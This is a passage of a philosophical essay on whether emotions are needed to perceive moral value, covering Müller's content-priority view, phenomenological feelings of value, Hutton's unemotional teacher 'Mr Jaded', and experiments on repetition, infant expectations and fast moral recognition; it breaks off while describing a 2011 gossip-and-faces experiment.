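
You can't be afraid of a dog unless you see it, hear it or have some belief about it, whereas you can see the redness of a tomato without first being aware of it in some other way. In *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, Deonna and Teroni use the term "cognitive bases" for the states that supply an emotion with its object. Nadia's indignation is based on seeing the two papers, but it could have been based on remembering them or on Ben telling her his grade. Deonna and Teroni think this variety counts against treating emotions as perceptions. Seeing an object requires light and an unobstructed view, whereas someone can regret a lack of justice in her country, which no one could see.

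None of these cognitive bases has to represent value. Deonna and Teroni describe a hunter who sees an indistinct shape, hears heavy breathing, and learns from the gamekeeper that a wild boar is about to attack. They accept that fear makes the hunter aware of the boar's dangerousness, although they deny that fear is a perception. So the argument from cognitive bases is compatible with Nadia first becoming aware of the unfairness by being indignant.

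For this reason, Milona and Naar think, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, that the first response to the argument should be "So what?" Defenders of emotion-free perception should agree, because on Audi's account we see an injustice only by seeing something else, such as the unequal handout. If emotion couldn't give us access to injustice because it requires prior awareness of the handout, Audi's moral perception couldn't either.

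### Knowledge from dependent emotions

A harder question is whether an emotion that depends on other states can give us knowledge of value. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood thinks that emotions lack the causal contact with their objects that perceptions have. We seem able to explain Nadia's indignation by what she saw and her disposition to be indignant at that sort of thing, without appealing to the unfairness itself.

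Milona and Naar answer with an example about vision. The round opening of a jar looks round from directly above and from an angle, although different light reaches your eyes. Your visual system treats many patterns of light as signs of the same shape. The jar's shape is still part of the explanation of why it looks round, since you would probably not have received light of the right type if the jar had been square. Similarly, Nadia would have been just as indignant if the teacher had taken marks off for her accent. Her indignation depends on her seeing something of a certain broad type, and she might not have seen anything of that type if nothing unfair had happened.

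This reply works only if Nadia's disposition responds to unfairness. A student who is indignant at every C is responding to disappointing grades, fair or not. So Milona and Naar show that an emotion can have a cognitive base and still be in causal contact with value, but not that our emotions are in such contact.

Now suppose Nadia never sees Ben's paper and only hears about it from him. Milona and Naar borrow a distinction from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who holds that we really see things through photographs but not through drawings. A camera records a scene mechanically, whereas a drawing depends on what the artist believed about it. Milona and Naar suggest that an emotion can directly justify a belief about value only if the mental state it is based on similarly does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Seeing and genuine remembering qualify, but most beliefs do not. If Nadia relies on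 Ben's word, she has to infer that her grade is unfair from both her belief about his grade and her indignation.

Robert Cowan's view, as Milona and Naar report it, gives emotion a larger role. An emotion can depend on a justified belief and still immediately justify an evaluative belief, provided the emotion's content differs from that of the belief it depends on. Nadia believes that Ben got an A for the same answers. Her indignation adds that this is unfair, which is not part of the content of that belief, so it generates new justification even though she would not be indignant without the belief. Milona and Naar reply that the view may be undermotivated, because it is not clear that any other attitude justifies beliefs immediately only when a further attitude is justified.

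Cowan's view seems to fit the example better. Even when Nadia looks at the papers herself, she relies on beliefs about what the letters mean and how teachers are supposed to mark tests. Milona and Naar allow that some simple perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is something red over there, may be mechanical enough to satisfy their restriction. But few moral emotions rest on beliefs that simple, so the restriction might leave emotion with little direct access to injustice.

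Emotions about imagined events raise a different problem. If Nadia only imagines a teacher marking this way, there is no unfair grade for her indignation to represent. Milona and Naar don't want to call her indignation an illusion, because it seems a fitting response to what she imagines. They propose that the indignation presents the grade as something that *would be* unfair. Their proposal would also help Hutton with the case of Wilma, who changed her mind about slavery by reading a novel.

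All these replies assume that the cognitive base is non-evaluative. If Nadia already has justification for thinking the grade unfair, Cowan's condition no longer holds, because her indignation has the same content as the earlier state. Milona and Naar describe a dilemma for anyone who bases all substantive knowledge of value on emotion. If the earlier evaluative state is justified without emotion, or can justify beliefs, then some knowledge of value does not come from emotion. If it is neither justified nor able to justify anything, it is hard to see how an emotion that depends on it could be either.

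### The argument from prior awareness of value

Müller (2021), in *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*, argues that the earlier state has to be evaluative. The argument relies on a distinction between two senses of "response". Sunburn is the skin's response to sunlight, and skin does not need to be aware of the sun. When a court responds to an offence with a sentence, however, the offence is its reason for the sentence, so the court must know about it. Müller thinks that emotions are responses in the same sense as the sentence. Applied to Nadia, the argument goes like this:

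1. Nadia's indignation is directed at her grade.
2. To be indignant at the grade is to respond to it, so the grade is her reason for being indignant.
3. Nadia can respond to something as a reason only if she is already aware of it.
4. The bare fact that she got a C does not make her indignation intelligible. It does so only if she takes the grade to be unfair.
5. So she must be aware of the grade as unfair before she is indignant.

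One objection is that Nadia might explain her indignation by saying "Ben gave the same answers", without mentioning unfairness. Müller replies that such facts are reasons for an emotion only because of their connection with a value. A dog's sharp teeth are a reason for fear if they make the dog dangerous, but a reason for contentment if you need a guard dog. Similarly, the fact that Ben got a better grade for the same answers might please his parents. It makes sense of Nadia's indignation only insofar as it makes the grading unfair.

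If the argument is sound, some awareness of value is not an emotion. The earlier awareness can't always be another emotion, because that emotion would also be a response to value and would need a still earlier awareness, and so on without end. The argument therefore threatens the identity claim, and also the dependence claim if no emotion produced the non-emotional awareness.

Both claims are about *perceptual* awareness, but the argument leaves open what kind of awareness comes before emotion. Nadia might have inferred that the grade was unfair from the principle that equal answers deserve equal grades. She would then have grasped the unfairness without emotion, but not through moral perception. Müller suggests that we perceive things as good or bad before we respond to them, but thinks the argument succeeds without any such account. The awareness also need not be knowledge, since Müller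 allows that people respond to merely apparent value, as when a student is indignant at a fair grade.

The step from (4) to (5) is the most doubtful. Everyone can agree that Nadia's indignation makes sense only if the grade strikes her as unfair, but it doesn't follow that the grade has to strike her as unfair *first*, because being indignant may be how it strikes her that way. Müller replies in *Knowing Value and Acknowledging Value* that we don't respond to things with awareness. It makes sense to say that Nadia responded to the grade with indignation, but not with perception. If emotions are responses and perceptions are not, then emotions are not perceptions. De Sousa (2022), in *Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing?*, takes Müller to be charging the perceptual theory with incoherence, because it requires an emotion to apprehend a value and respond to it at the same time.

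A perceptual theorist could avoid the charge by dividing the emotion into parts. *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* distinguishes the view that an emotion is only a representation of value from the view that this representation is one part of it. On the second view, Nadia's indignation might include both an appearance of unfairness and an urge to confront the teacher. The urge could be a response to the appearance, so no single part would have to both apprehend the unfairness and respond to it. The identity claim would still depend on whether the appearance could occur without the rest of the emotion. If Nadia could have it without being indignant, it would be strange to insist that it was part of an emotion.

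If emotions don't make us aware of value, they must do something else. Müller thinks that we acknowledge value by feeling them. Someone who judges that a loved one is gone forever but feels no grief has accepted a fact without fully acknowledging the loss as a loss. Likewise, if Nadia notices the unfairness and shrugs, she has not fully acknowledged it. This description is at least as plausible as saying that people who feel nothing are not fully aware of the value, because the person who shrugs may know exactly what has happened.

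Müller also ties the earlier evaluation to what a person cares about. If Nadia cares about fair treatment, that concern is the standard by which she evaluates the grade before she has any emotion about it. She can care about fairness all week and feel nothing about it most of the time. So on this account she might notice the unfairness without feeling anything at that moment, but it does not follow that someone who had never cared about anything could notice it.

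### Whether anyone notices the value first

Mitchell (2019), in *Pre-Emotional Value Awareness and the Content-Priority View*, argues that the reasons for believing we are aware of value before emotion responds to it require this awareness to be a conscious state of the person, and that every existing account of this state has problems. Mitchell claims only that nobody has yet described such a state persuasively, not that there could be none.

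Sudden emotions are one problem for the view that we grasp value before emotion responds to it. If a car rushes at you as you step into the road, you are terrified at once and don't seem to notice the danger first. Nadia may likewise feel indignant the moment she sees Ben's A. Müller replies that the emotion may follow too quickly for us to notice what came before it, but that we can investigate afterwards by imagining the event differently and seeing what "clicks". For example, if you back away from someone who stands too close while talking, you can imagine that person at various distances and discover the boundary that mattered to you. Müller thinks the same method can show that you were terrified of the car *as a threat*, and so had already apprehended it as one.

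Nadia could try this by imagining that Ben had given better answers. If her indignation disappeared, she could conclude that she had been responding to unequal grades for equal work. But a theorist who thinks she needs only a non-evaluative base would predict the same result. The method can show which features of the situation made her indignant, but not whether she was aware of them as unfair before she became indignant.

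Müller also suggests that the earlier state may be of a kind philosophers have not yet properly described. People use words correctly without being able to state the rules for using them, and some philosophers explain this by positing implicit knowledge. Müller thinks the prior awareness of value might be similar. This makes it more credible that something evaluative comes before the emotion, but less clear that it is an experience. If Nadia unconsciously classified the grade as unfair, her indignation could still be her first conscious awareness of the unfairness.

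A case with a longer delay would be better evidence. Suppose Nadia is exhausted when she compares the papers on Friday. The unfairness strikes her then, but she becomes indignant only on Saturday, after she has slept. Her indignation would naturally be described as a response to something she had already noticed. A critic would have to say that on Friday she merely judged the grade unfair, or that she was already faintly indignant.

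### Feelings of value

On another view, Nadia had a *feeling of value* on Friday, which is distinct from both a judgement and an emotion. In ordinary English, she would say that she felt the unfairness. The idea comes from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that starts by describing first-person experience, and especially from Max Scheler and other early twentieth-century phenomenologists. *Feeling as Consciousness of Value* (Vendrell Ferran 2021) defends it against the views that we become aware of value through judgement, emotion or perception.

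Vendrell Ferran gives several reasons for distinguishing this feeling from an emotion. We can respond to one value with different emotions, as when one person admires something good and another envies it. We can experience something as unfair without being indignant. The two also unfold differently over time. Nadia's indignation may last all afternoon, starting hot and ending as a dull resentment. Her feeling of the unfairness is over in a moment, like noticing something, although she can have it again each time she looks at the papers. Finally, we can be struck by the cheerfulness of a field of flowers while we are sad.

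The difference in duration shows that a long episode of indignation is not identical to the momentary feeling, but the feeling could still be the first moment of the indignation. The example of admiration and envy can also be challenged, because someone who envies a good thing may be representing another person's advantage as well as the thing's goodness. If we could experience unfairness without indignation, that would settle the matter, but defenders of the identity claim deny that we can.

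Phenomenologists disagree about whether feeling a value comes before the emotion that responds to it. Vendrell Ferran reports that John Drummond and Anthony Steinbock treat the feeling of value as one element within an emotional experience, whereas Kevin Mulligan and others treat it as logically prior to the emotion. Hammond (2019), in *Feeling Values*, also draws on Scheler and on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, but concludes that emotional experiences themselves present us with value. Careful description of experience has therefore not produced agreement that the feeling is a separate state from the emotion.

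Critics object that we don't find a feeling of value when we look for one in ourselves. Vendrell Ferran answers that the feeling is too brief to catch, and that the emotion it usually triggers is longer, more intense and more noticeable in the body. This explains how we could overlook a feeling of value, but it is not evidence that we have one. The evidence Vendrell Ferran offers is that we recognise afterwards that we were indignant because we felt the unfairness, but this has the same weakness as Müller's method.

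The feeling of value has a cognitive base too. Vendrell Ferran agrees with Drummond that Nadia can feel the unfairness only if she perceives, remembers or imagines the non-evaluative facts on which it depends. This feeling can make Nadia aware that the grade is unfair, and so bad, but Vendrell Ferran denies that it is a feeling of what anyone ought to do. To conclude that the teacher was obliged to give her an A, Nadia would have to make a further judgement, which her feeling might support.

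### Whether the feeling is affective

If Nadia becomes aware of the unfairness through a feeling that is not an emotion, the identity claim is false. It could still be true that every perceptual awareness of value consists of an affective state. Vendrell Ferran accepts something close to this, holding that we apprehend value only through feeling and that this feeling is affective.

But Vendrell Ferran's main reason for calling the feeling affective is that it presents the world in evaluative terms, which she takes to be the mark of all affective states. By this standard, any experience of unfairness is affective, even if it feels neither good nor bad, and so is Audi's felt unfittingness. Her claim that the feeling is affective then becomes nearly true by definition, and it no longer conflicts with the idea that someone could perceive injustice while feeling nothing positive or negative.

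In the narrower sense, in which affect has to feel positive or negative, the question is open. Mulligan thinks that awareness of value is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Vendrell Ferran thinks this is often but not always true, because being aware of something ugly feels different from being aware of something beautiful, and we prefer the latter partly for that reason. Dietrich von Hildebrand, another phenomenologist, at first wrote of both "seeing" and "feeling" a value, and later described apprehending value as a kind of cognition. If Mulligan is right about Nadia's experience on Friday, her experience is a counterexample to the claim about affect in this narrower sense, even though Mulligan calls it a feeling.

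To show that the earlier awareness contains no affect, we would need a way to detect affect that doesn't assume every experience of value has it. Nadia's own report would not be enough, since she could miss a faint unpleasant feeling as easily as the feeling of value itself. Suppose researchers found that her brain distinguished her C from Ben's A before it showed any sign of positive or negative feeling. Her brain might have registered only that the grades differed, which belongs to the cognitive base. To rule this out, the researchers would have to include cases where unequal grades are fair because Ben's answers were better, and cases where equal grades are unfair because Nadia's were better. They couldn't just compare a fair grade with an unfair one in otherwise identical circumstances, because a difference in fairness always depends on some other difference. If the early response varied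 with unfairness across many such cases, and Nadia was conscious of the unfairness at that stage, this would be good evidence that awareness of value can come before affect.

Another approach would be to block Nadia's feelings temporarily, as with the drugged Fred, and see whether the unfairness still struck her. To support perception without emotion, it would have to strike her as immediately as before, including when she had no principle to apply or when her principles implied that the grade was fair. If it no longer struck her, her feelings might have been part of the awareness, or they might only have kept her attention on the grades.

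## Whether a trained observer can see wrongness and feel nothing

Hutton found no convincing example of unemotional moral experience in the literature, where most authors use scenes that would upset almost anyone, such as the burning cat. To test emotional intuitionism, Hutton therefore invented Mr Jaded, a teacher of many years who never misses a rude pupil. Mr Jaded can't state the rule he goes by, only that he "knows rudeness when he sees it". Insolence used to make him angry, but now he sends offenders to the headteacher and reports feeling nothing.

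Mr Jaded apparently has neither premises from which to infer that a pupil is being rude nor any emotion about it. If that is right, and he really perceives the rudeness, then the identity claim and the dependence claim are false. Hutton assumes that rudeness is a moral property, but you can substitute another one if you doubt it. He answers that Mr Jaded may be having emotions he can't detect or drawing inferences he can't describe, either of which would save emotional intuitionism.

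### When anger fades

Mr Jaded is imaginary, but repetition does dull people's anger at wrongdoing. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) ran experiments with 3,301 participants and found that people judge a wrong less severely after reading its description several times. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron then tested this in daily life by texting 607 people five headlines a day for 15 days. Some headlines described invented corporate wrongs, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and participants saw some of these many times. On the sixteenth day, participants rated eight familiar wrongs and eight new ones.

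Participants were less angry about the familiar wrongs but rated them almost as unethical as the new ones (79.40 versus 80.85 out of 100). Seeing a wrong sixteen times rather than once lowered the rating by an estimated average of only about two points.

If people judge how wrong an act is by how angry they currently feel, they should judge it less harshly when they are less angry. Participants' judgments did become less harsh, and the fall in anger statistically accounted for about two thirds of the change, but the change was tiny. Emotional intuitionists can reply that the participants were still somewhat angry, and that anyone can infer from familiar principles that slapping a baby for crying, as someone did in one headline, is wrong. The study can't rule this out. Its participants also read the same headlines repeatedly, whereas Mr Jaded sees new rudeness every day, and they rated how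 bad an act was, which is different from noticing it. A real Mr Jaded might notice every rude remark but judge each one a little more leniently than he did in his first year.

Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, separated feelings from verdicts more fully. Repetition usually made their participants slightly more lenient. In one experiment in the paper's online supplement, 807 people rated repeated wrongs 72.58 on average and new ones 75.67. However, when the researchers pointed out that each repeated wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition still dulled people's feelings but no longer softened their verdicts. Brady and Effron think people took the reactions as a sign of how notorious the wrong was, which made up for their weaker feelings. So a verdict need not follow the judge's own feelings, though a verdict based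 on other people's reactions is not a perception.

### Emotions that escape notice

David Hume thought that some passions are so calm that we know them mainly by their effects. Hutton suggests that Mr Jaded's readiness to punish rude pupils could be the effect of such a passion. But Hume believed that all motivation comes from passions, so he had to attribute every punishment to one. Someone who doesn't share that belief can suppose that Mr Jaded sends pupils out because it is his job.

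Hutton also cites laboratory evidence. If experimenters flash a picture of a spider for about 25 milliseconds and then show a neutral picture, people don't consciously see the spider. They may still frown and sweat, and their hearts may beat faster, but they often report no feeling. Hidden pictures of happy or angry faces can also change how much people think a drink is worth.

These experiments make unnoticed emotions plausible, but their participants were unaware of the picture, whereas Mr Jaded sees his pupils. When a hidden face makes a drink seem more valuable, the reaction is also unrelated to the drink's actual qualities. Mr Jaded's hidden emotion would have to be much more sensitive to what he sees, because he can tell an insolent yawn from a tired one.

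Hutton points out that we could check a real Mr Jaded for the bodily reactions and brain activity that go with anger and dislike. We could show him clips of rude pupils and of pupils making similar movements without being rude, and see whether he frowns or sweats only at the rudeness. We should also test newer teachers who admit to being angry, to make sure the instruments can detect this sort of anger. If his colleagues reacted clearly and he didn't react at all, that would be good evidence that he has no emotion.

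If Mr Jaded did react, the result would be harder to interpret. His pulse may quicken because he has already recognised the rudeness and is about to deal with it. Even if the reaction came first, his verdict might not depend on it. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the reaction and see whether he started missing rudeness. If he did, that still wouldn't establish the identity claim. In the 2024 paper, Hutton takes seriously the idea that emotions change how things look, and a trace of irritation might make a pupil's slouch look insolent. Mr Jaded would then need the irritation, but he would be judging by how the slouch looked.

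Mr Jaded may or may not feel his hidden emotion. Hutton notes that an emotion can affect someone's overall experience without the person being able to pick it out, as when you realise that a humming fridge has been annoying you only once it stops. If Mr Jaded's emotion is like that, he does feel something. If it is entirely unconscious, he detects rudeness while feeling nothing, which is what the opponents of emotional intuitionism thought possible. This would not refute Hutton's view, because Mr Jaded's belief could still rest on the emotion, but the view would no longer be about what moral perceivers feel.

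### Rules and analogies he can't state

Even if Mr Jaded has no hidden emotions, he may still be inferring that a pupil is rude. Hutton observes that putting principles into words is a skill people learn by studying subjects like philosophy. A teacher without that skill may have general beliefs about rudeness that he cannot state. On this account, Mr Jaded's old anger gave him beliefs about what is rude, which he now applies to new pupils. This is close to Väyrynen's account of trained judgement, except that Hutton traces the beliefs back to emotion.

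If Mr Jaded has unstated principles, he should be able to recognise them when somebody else states them. Researchers could collect his verdicts on a few hundred clips, work out rules that fit half the verdicts, and check whether those rules predict the other half and whether he accepts them. Accurate prediction alone would be weak evidence that he holds such principles, because rules could also predict which trees a forester will call pines, even if the forester simply recognises them by sight.

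Changing Mr Jaded's beliefs would be more informative. Suppose a new pupil looks away whenever Mr Jaded speaks to him, and Mr Jaded learns that children in the boy's family do this to show respect. If his verdict that the boy is rude came from a belief about eye contact, correcting the belief should correct the verdict. If the boy still looks rude to him, something other than his present beliefs is responsible, though it might only be habit.

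Hutton also suggests that Mr Jaded could be reasoning by analogy. Last year's muttered insult was rude, today's is similar in the relevant respects, and so today's is rude. He would need no general principle, but he would need a similar earlier case for each new one. Hutton thinks that after so many years Mr Jaded could probably point to one, and we could ask him to. We could also show him something new to him, such as a pupil joining an online lesson with a picture of a sleeping teacher as his background. If he relies on analogy, he should hesitate or go wrong when he remembers nothing similar.

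The difficulty is the phrase "in the relevant respects". Two yawns can look alike although one pupil wants the teacher to know he is bored and the other has been up all night with a sick brother. To match a new yawn with the right old one, Mr Jaded must already be able to tell what determines whether a yawn is rude. If he uses a rule to do this, he has a principle after all. Otherwise, we still have to explain the ability we started with.

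### A radiologist's eye

A radiologist might glance at a chest scan and see a tumour without being able to fully explain how she knew. She reports no feelings about it. Perhaps she has an unnoticed sense of dread, follows rules she can't state, or compares the scan with thousands of others she has seen. If these possibilities are enough to show that Mr Jaded doesn't perceive rudeness, they seem enough to show that she doesn't perceive tumours.

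Nobody expects a radiologist who stops dreading tumours to stop finding them, so it is hard to take seriously the idea that she still dreads them without noticing. Hutton would say that the moral case is different, because Barney, who felt nothing while watching "Roots", would probably not have changed his mind about slavery. But Barney's case suggests at most that people need emotion to form a new moral outlook, and Mr Jaded formed his long ago.

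The inferential explanations fit both experts equally well. Some philosophers would accept this and say that we perceive only things like shapes and shades, and infer the rest using trained judgement. This position is consistent, but it makes the reply to Mr Jaded depend on a general theory of perception that has nothing to do with emotion.

A biopsy can show the radiologist that she was wrong, whereas Mr Jaded has mostly other people's opinions to correct him. He probably also relies more on background knowledge than she does, because whether a remark is rude depends on who makes it and what came before. It doesn't follow that he infers the rudeness. Background knowledge might make him sensitive to rudeness without giving him premises, which is how Audi thinks it works when we hear an insult.

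Hutton's replies show that Mr Jaded is not a clear counterexample. But emotional intuitionism would become untestable if its defenders could switch between the replies whenever a test went badly. They could say that an expert with no bodily reaction must be inferring, and that one who isn't inferring must have an emotion too faint to measure. To avoid this, they should say in advance what they would accept as a counterexample. A fair candidate would be a teacher who has no bodily reaction to rudeness, recognises kinds of rudeness he has never met before, and can still find that a pupil looks rude after deciding that the pupil isn't.

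### Concepts that only emotion can teach

Even such a teacher would not refute the developmental claim if, like Mr Jaded, he had been angry at rude pupils for years before he stopped feeling anything. Zagzebski's *Emotion and moral judgment* (2003) gives a reason to think that those years mattered. She calls concepts like "rude", "pitiful" and "contemptible" thick affective concepts because they combine thought and feeling inseparably, so that to see a man as pitiful is to pity him. She thinks that the most basic moral judgements apply such a concept to something, as in "That is rude".

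Such judgements can later go through what Zagzebski calls "thinning", where you come to see *that* someone is contemptible without feeling contempt. On Zagzebski's account, you can't see someone *as* contemptible without feeling it. By this standard, Mr Jaded sees that his pupils are rude but no longer sees them as rude. That is a plausible description of him, but it doesn't show that he has stopped perceiving rudeness, because Zagzebski has made feeling part of what it is to see something as rude. No unfeeling observer could meet that definition, however quick and accurate.

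Hutton mentions the related idea that rudeness is a "historically affective concept", which people can acquire only on the basis of emotion. This would help explain where Mr Jaded got the old judgements from which he now infers. Hutton doesn't rely heavily on this idea, because there might be other unfeeling experts whose skill involves no such concept.

It is also unclear that people need to feel emotion to learn what rudeness is. A girl who never takes offence could learn which remarks upset other people and call those remarks rude. She would make mistakes when a touchy person got upset over a harmless remark or a thick-skinned person laughed off an insult, so she would also have to learn when people have good reason to be offended. She might do this by listening to what they say about respect. Her understanding of rudeness would then depend on other people's emotions but not her own.

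Even if she couldn't learn the concept, the developmental claim would not follow. Other moral concepts, such as unfairness, might be easier to learn without emotion. Audi also holds that a child can perceive an injustice before having the concept of injustice, so someone who lacked a moral concept might still perceive what it refers to.

In *Anger and moral judgment*, Pettigrove and Tanaka discuss people who feel no anger because they are patient rather than worn out. Cassian, Śāntideva and Maimonides, from the Christian, Buddhist and Jewish traditions, all considered patience characteristic of mature moral agents. Pettigrove and Tanaka argue that patient people can judge an act to be wrong even when they neither feel nor plan to feel anger at it. If so, Mr Jaded's calm need not be a defect.

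This is a good objection to anyone who ties moral judgement to anger in particular, but patient people may feel sorrow or compassion instead, and many of them must have been angry at wrongs before they learned not to be. People who never had typical emotions are a better test of the developmental claim.

### Infants and things that are "off"

McGrath cites *Infants expect some degree of positive and negative reciprocity between strangers*, by Kyong-sun Jin and colleagues (2024), as evidence that moral education builds on an early reaction to things that are "off". Infants aged 15 months watched live scenes with two women who appeared to be strangers. The first woman either gave the second cookies or stole hers. Later, when the first woman was trying to achieve a goal, the second helped her, ignored her need for help or harmed her.

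Only two of the six combinations surprised the infants, when the second woman harmed someone who had given her cookies and when she helped someone who had stolen from her. They were not surprised when she stayed neutral, and neither action surprised them if she did not knowingly direct it at the first woman. Earlier studies had suggested that without the gift or the theft, infants accept all three responses.

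Other researchers have found something similar with fairness. According to *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*, infants of 12 to 15 months look longer when someone divides four items three to one than when the split is even. One study found no expectation of an even split at 6 and 9 months, and another found one at 10 months. The related finding that infants prefer people who act kindly may be less secure. *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* cites evidence that this preference is weaker, or develops later, than researchers first thought.

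McGrath treats the reaction that something is "off" as affective. But infants look longer at what they didn't expect, and the unexpected need not feel bad. The infants were also surprised when a woman helped someone who had robbed her, which many adults would call generous. So they may have been responding to a departure from how people usually treat each other, rather than to anything like wrongness. If moral perception develops from surprise that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, these studies don't support the developmental claim. They would even suggest that the earliest stage of moral learning requires no emotion, though children may need emotion later to learn which surprising acts are wrong.

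McGrath gives affect its largest role at that later stage. As children learn, they come to respond negatively to what is morally bad and positively to what is good. In a sensitive adult, affect draws attention to the morally important parts of a scene. It may also help the adult move from how the scene looks to the judgement that someone is being cruel.

McGrath says that affect is "not essential" to perceptual moral judgement. We seem able to make such judgements even while feeling an emotion that points the other way. McGrath can therefore take Mr Jaded at his word without looking for a hidden emotion or inference. He can know that a pupil is rude without having what she calls a moral experience, just as you can know the colour of a friend's shirt without seeing it.

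McGrath's answer seems better than Hutton's because she doesn't have to guess what is going on inside Mr Jaded. But it doesn't amount to moral perception without emotion, because on her account moral content may first appear in the judgement. In that case, Mr Jaded sees only what the pupil does and then judges, without inference, that it is rude.

### What Maria von Herbert lacks

Even if unfeeling people can make justified moral judgements, McGrath thinks that affect gives privileged access to moral value. McGrath compares Maria von Herbert, who had studied Kant's ethics closely but felt that nothing attracted her, with Mary, the colour expert who has never seen colours. In McGrath's view, Maria lacks privileged access to moral value because she doesn't feel the "pull and repulsion" of things that matter morally, just as Mary lacks privileged access to colour.

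Maria might be missing something about what wrongness is like. Suppose she recovers, and a neighbour's cruelty to his dog repels her. If her case is like Mary's, she has learned something new about cruelty, as Mary seems to learn something about red when she first sees a ripe tomato. But Maria already knew that cruelty was wrong and why, and she may only have learned what it is like to be repelled by it.

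McGrath also describes a more practical deficit. Morally important features of Maria's surroundings don't catch her attention, and affect doesn't help her to classify them. She might know every moral principle and still walk past a crying child. This claim is about how well people notice wrongs, so experiments could test it. The deficit also distinguishes Maria from Mr Jaded, who misses nothing. Perhaps he can do without affect because his earlier anger taught him what to look for. He remembers what it was like to be angry at a rude pupil, so he is more like a painter who has gone colour-blind than like Mary.

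Even if McGrath is right about Maria, the case supports only the privilege claim. It suggests only that people who feel nothing have a poorer kind of access to value, or are worse at noticing it. The identity and dependence claims would be true only if it were impossible to perceive wrongness without emotion. The case doesn't support the developmental claim either, because McGrath doesn't say how Maria came to understand morality, or whether she could have done so if she had never felt anything.

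McGrath thinks privileged access would also explain why we are surprised when someone says "Julian is a fantastic person" and turns out never to have met him. We are surprised in the same way when someone praises Julian's guitar playing without having heard it. In both cases we expected the praise to come from experience. But the first speaker surprises us because she hasn't met Julian, not because she feels nothing about him. If she had spent years watching him look after a sick neighbour and had calmly concluded that he was fantastic, her judgement would not seem second-hand.

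## Experiments on fast visual judgement and moral attention

Mr Jaded recognises rudeness at once. If Väyrynen is right, he sees only what the pupil does and uses practised judgement to recognise it as rude. How much is left to judgement depends on how much people can pick up from a scene in a moment, which psychologists have tested.

In *Moral Thin-Slicing*, De Freitas and Hafri (2022) ran four studies in which people saw pictures of events for less than a tenth of a second and reliably identified the moral transgressions. According to the journal version (2024), their verdicts were consistent with the verdicts people gave with unlimited viewing time.

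To tell who is in the wrong in a picture of one woman pushing another off a chair, you need to know who is acting on whom and whether the act is harmful. De Freitas and Hafri call these the "atoms" of moral judgement, and they found that people extract each quickly and independently. Studies led by Hafri in 2013 and 2018 had already suggested that vision provides this kind of information. It was less clear whether people could combine the two atoms after a short look, because in some other tasks, such as finding one's bearings in an unfamiliar place, people fail to combine different sources of visual or spatial information.

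De Freitas and Hafri conclude that vision contributes more to moral judgement than the recognition of colours, objects and their positions. This helps defenders of moral perception respond to Väyrynen's objection that vision would have to represent complex events before it could represent their injustice. The studies suggest that vision can represent such events, at least when they involve simple physical harm.

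The studies give less support to the idea that vision also represents injustice. An observer who sees who is acting and that the act is harmful could identify the wrongdoer in most pictures by assuming that whoever does the harm is in the wrong, even if wrongness never entered the visual experience. Audi would say that this observer sees the wrong by seeing the harm, and Väyrynen would say that the observer sees the harm and judges the act wrong, but both would expect accurate answers.

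Pictures in which harm and wrongness don't coincide would be more informative. For example, a paramedic pressing hard on someone's chest may look like an attacker. If people condemned the paramedic after a glimpse but changed their minds after a longer look, they were probably responding to apparent harm at first. If they judged such cases correctly after only a glimpse, they must have taken in some of the context.

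A short exposure also differs from a short judgement. Participants can go on processing a picture after it has disappeared, and they answer later still. The short exposure restricts how much they can look at, but they can still have a feeling or apply a rule before they answer.

### Moral words and pyjamas

Another line of research uses words instead of scenes. In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked people whether each string was a word. In one study, each string appeared for 40 to 50 milliseconds before a second image replaced it to cut short visual processing. People recognised words like "justice", "victim" and "evil" more often than non-moral words of the same length and frequency. The advantage appeared only when the words were hard to make out.

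The emotional character of the moral words doesn't fully explain why they stood out. They scored higher than the other words on arousal and on how extreme and how positive or negative they were, but Vance and Werner report that the moral words kept an advantage when the analysis took these differences into account.

Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas*, offered a different explanation. They repeated the experiment with fashion words, such as "stiletto" and "pyjamas", and with transport words, such as "car" and "route". Both kinds were easier to recognise than unrelated words, although nobody thinks that human vision is specially sensitive to fashion or transport. Firestone and Scholl attribute this to semantic priming, in which reading one word makes related words easier to retrieve from memory. Reading "doctor", for example, makes it easier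 to recognise "nurse" a moment later. The moral words in the original experiment were related to one another, so each could have helped people to recognise the next.

The researchers who first reported the moral effect replied that similar results can have different causes. "Pilot" and "airport" belong together, whereas "kill" and "just" have little in common except that both concern morality, so they may not prime each other much. They also objected that their critics had not randomly assigned participants to the different experiments, and had reported the key evidence of priming only for fashion and transport words. They accepted that memory plays some part, but argued that moral words also reach awareness more easily because morality matters to people, as food words should for hungry people.

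The reply shows that the pyjamas experiment did not rule out a second cause, but does not establish that there was one. A list with only one moral word would be a better test, because no other moral words could prime it. Even if that word still stood out, the comparison with food suggests that people would be responding to whatever matters to them, moral or not.

Later recordings of brain activity have not settled the matter. In *The time-course of moral perception*, Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues (2020) again found that people recognised moral words more often. Brain activity over frontal areas differed between words and non-words about 200 milliseconds after they appeared. According to *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, a study of the time course of moral perception also found a larger late response to moral words, even after controlling for arousal and for how positive or negative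 the words were. A late response could reflect extra attention to a word the person has already recognised.

The dispute is part of a larger one about whether beliefs and emotions ever change what we see. In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl argue that they do not, against a large body of research claiming direct effects. If they are right, Orwell's guilt could not have made the hanging look wrong to him, and a trained inspector's beliefs could not make a handout look unjust. Their critics object that this argument defines perception too narrowly by leaving out attention and expectation. That objection might save the claim that morality affects perception in a broad sense, but it would not show that anyone's visual experience has moral content.

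### Two ways to misread the evidence

An effect on attention can be mistaken for an effect on how things look. Vance and Werner describe a 2011 experiment in which Anderson and colleagues paired photographs of neutral faces with gossip. One person "threw a chair at his classmate", another helped an old lady across the street, and another passed a man on the street. The researchers later showed a different picture to each of a participant's eyes, which makes people see the two pictures alternately instead of both at once. Participants saw faces that had been paired with discreditable gossip for longer.

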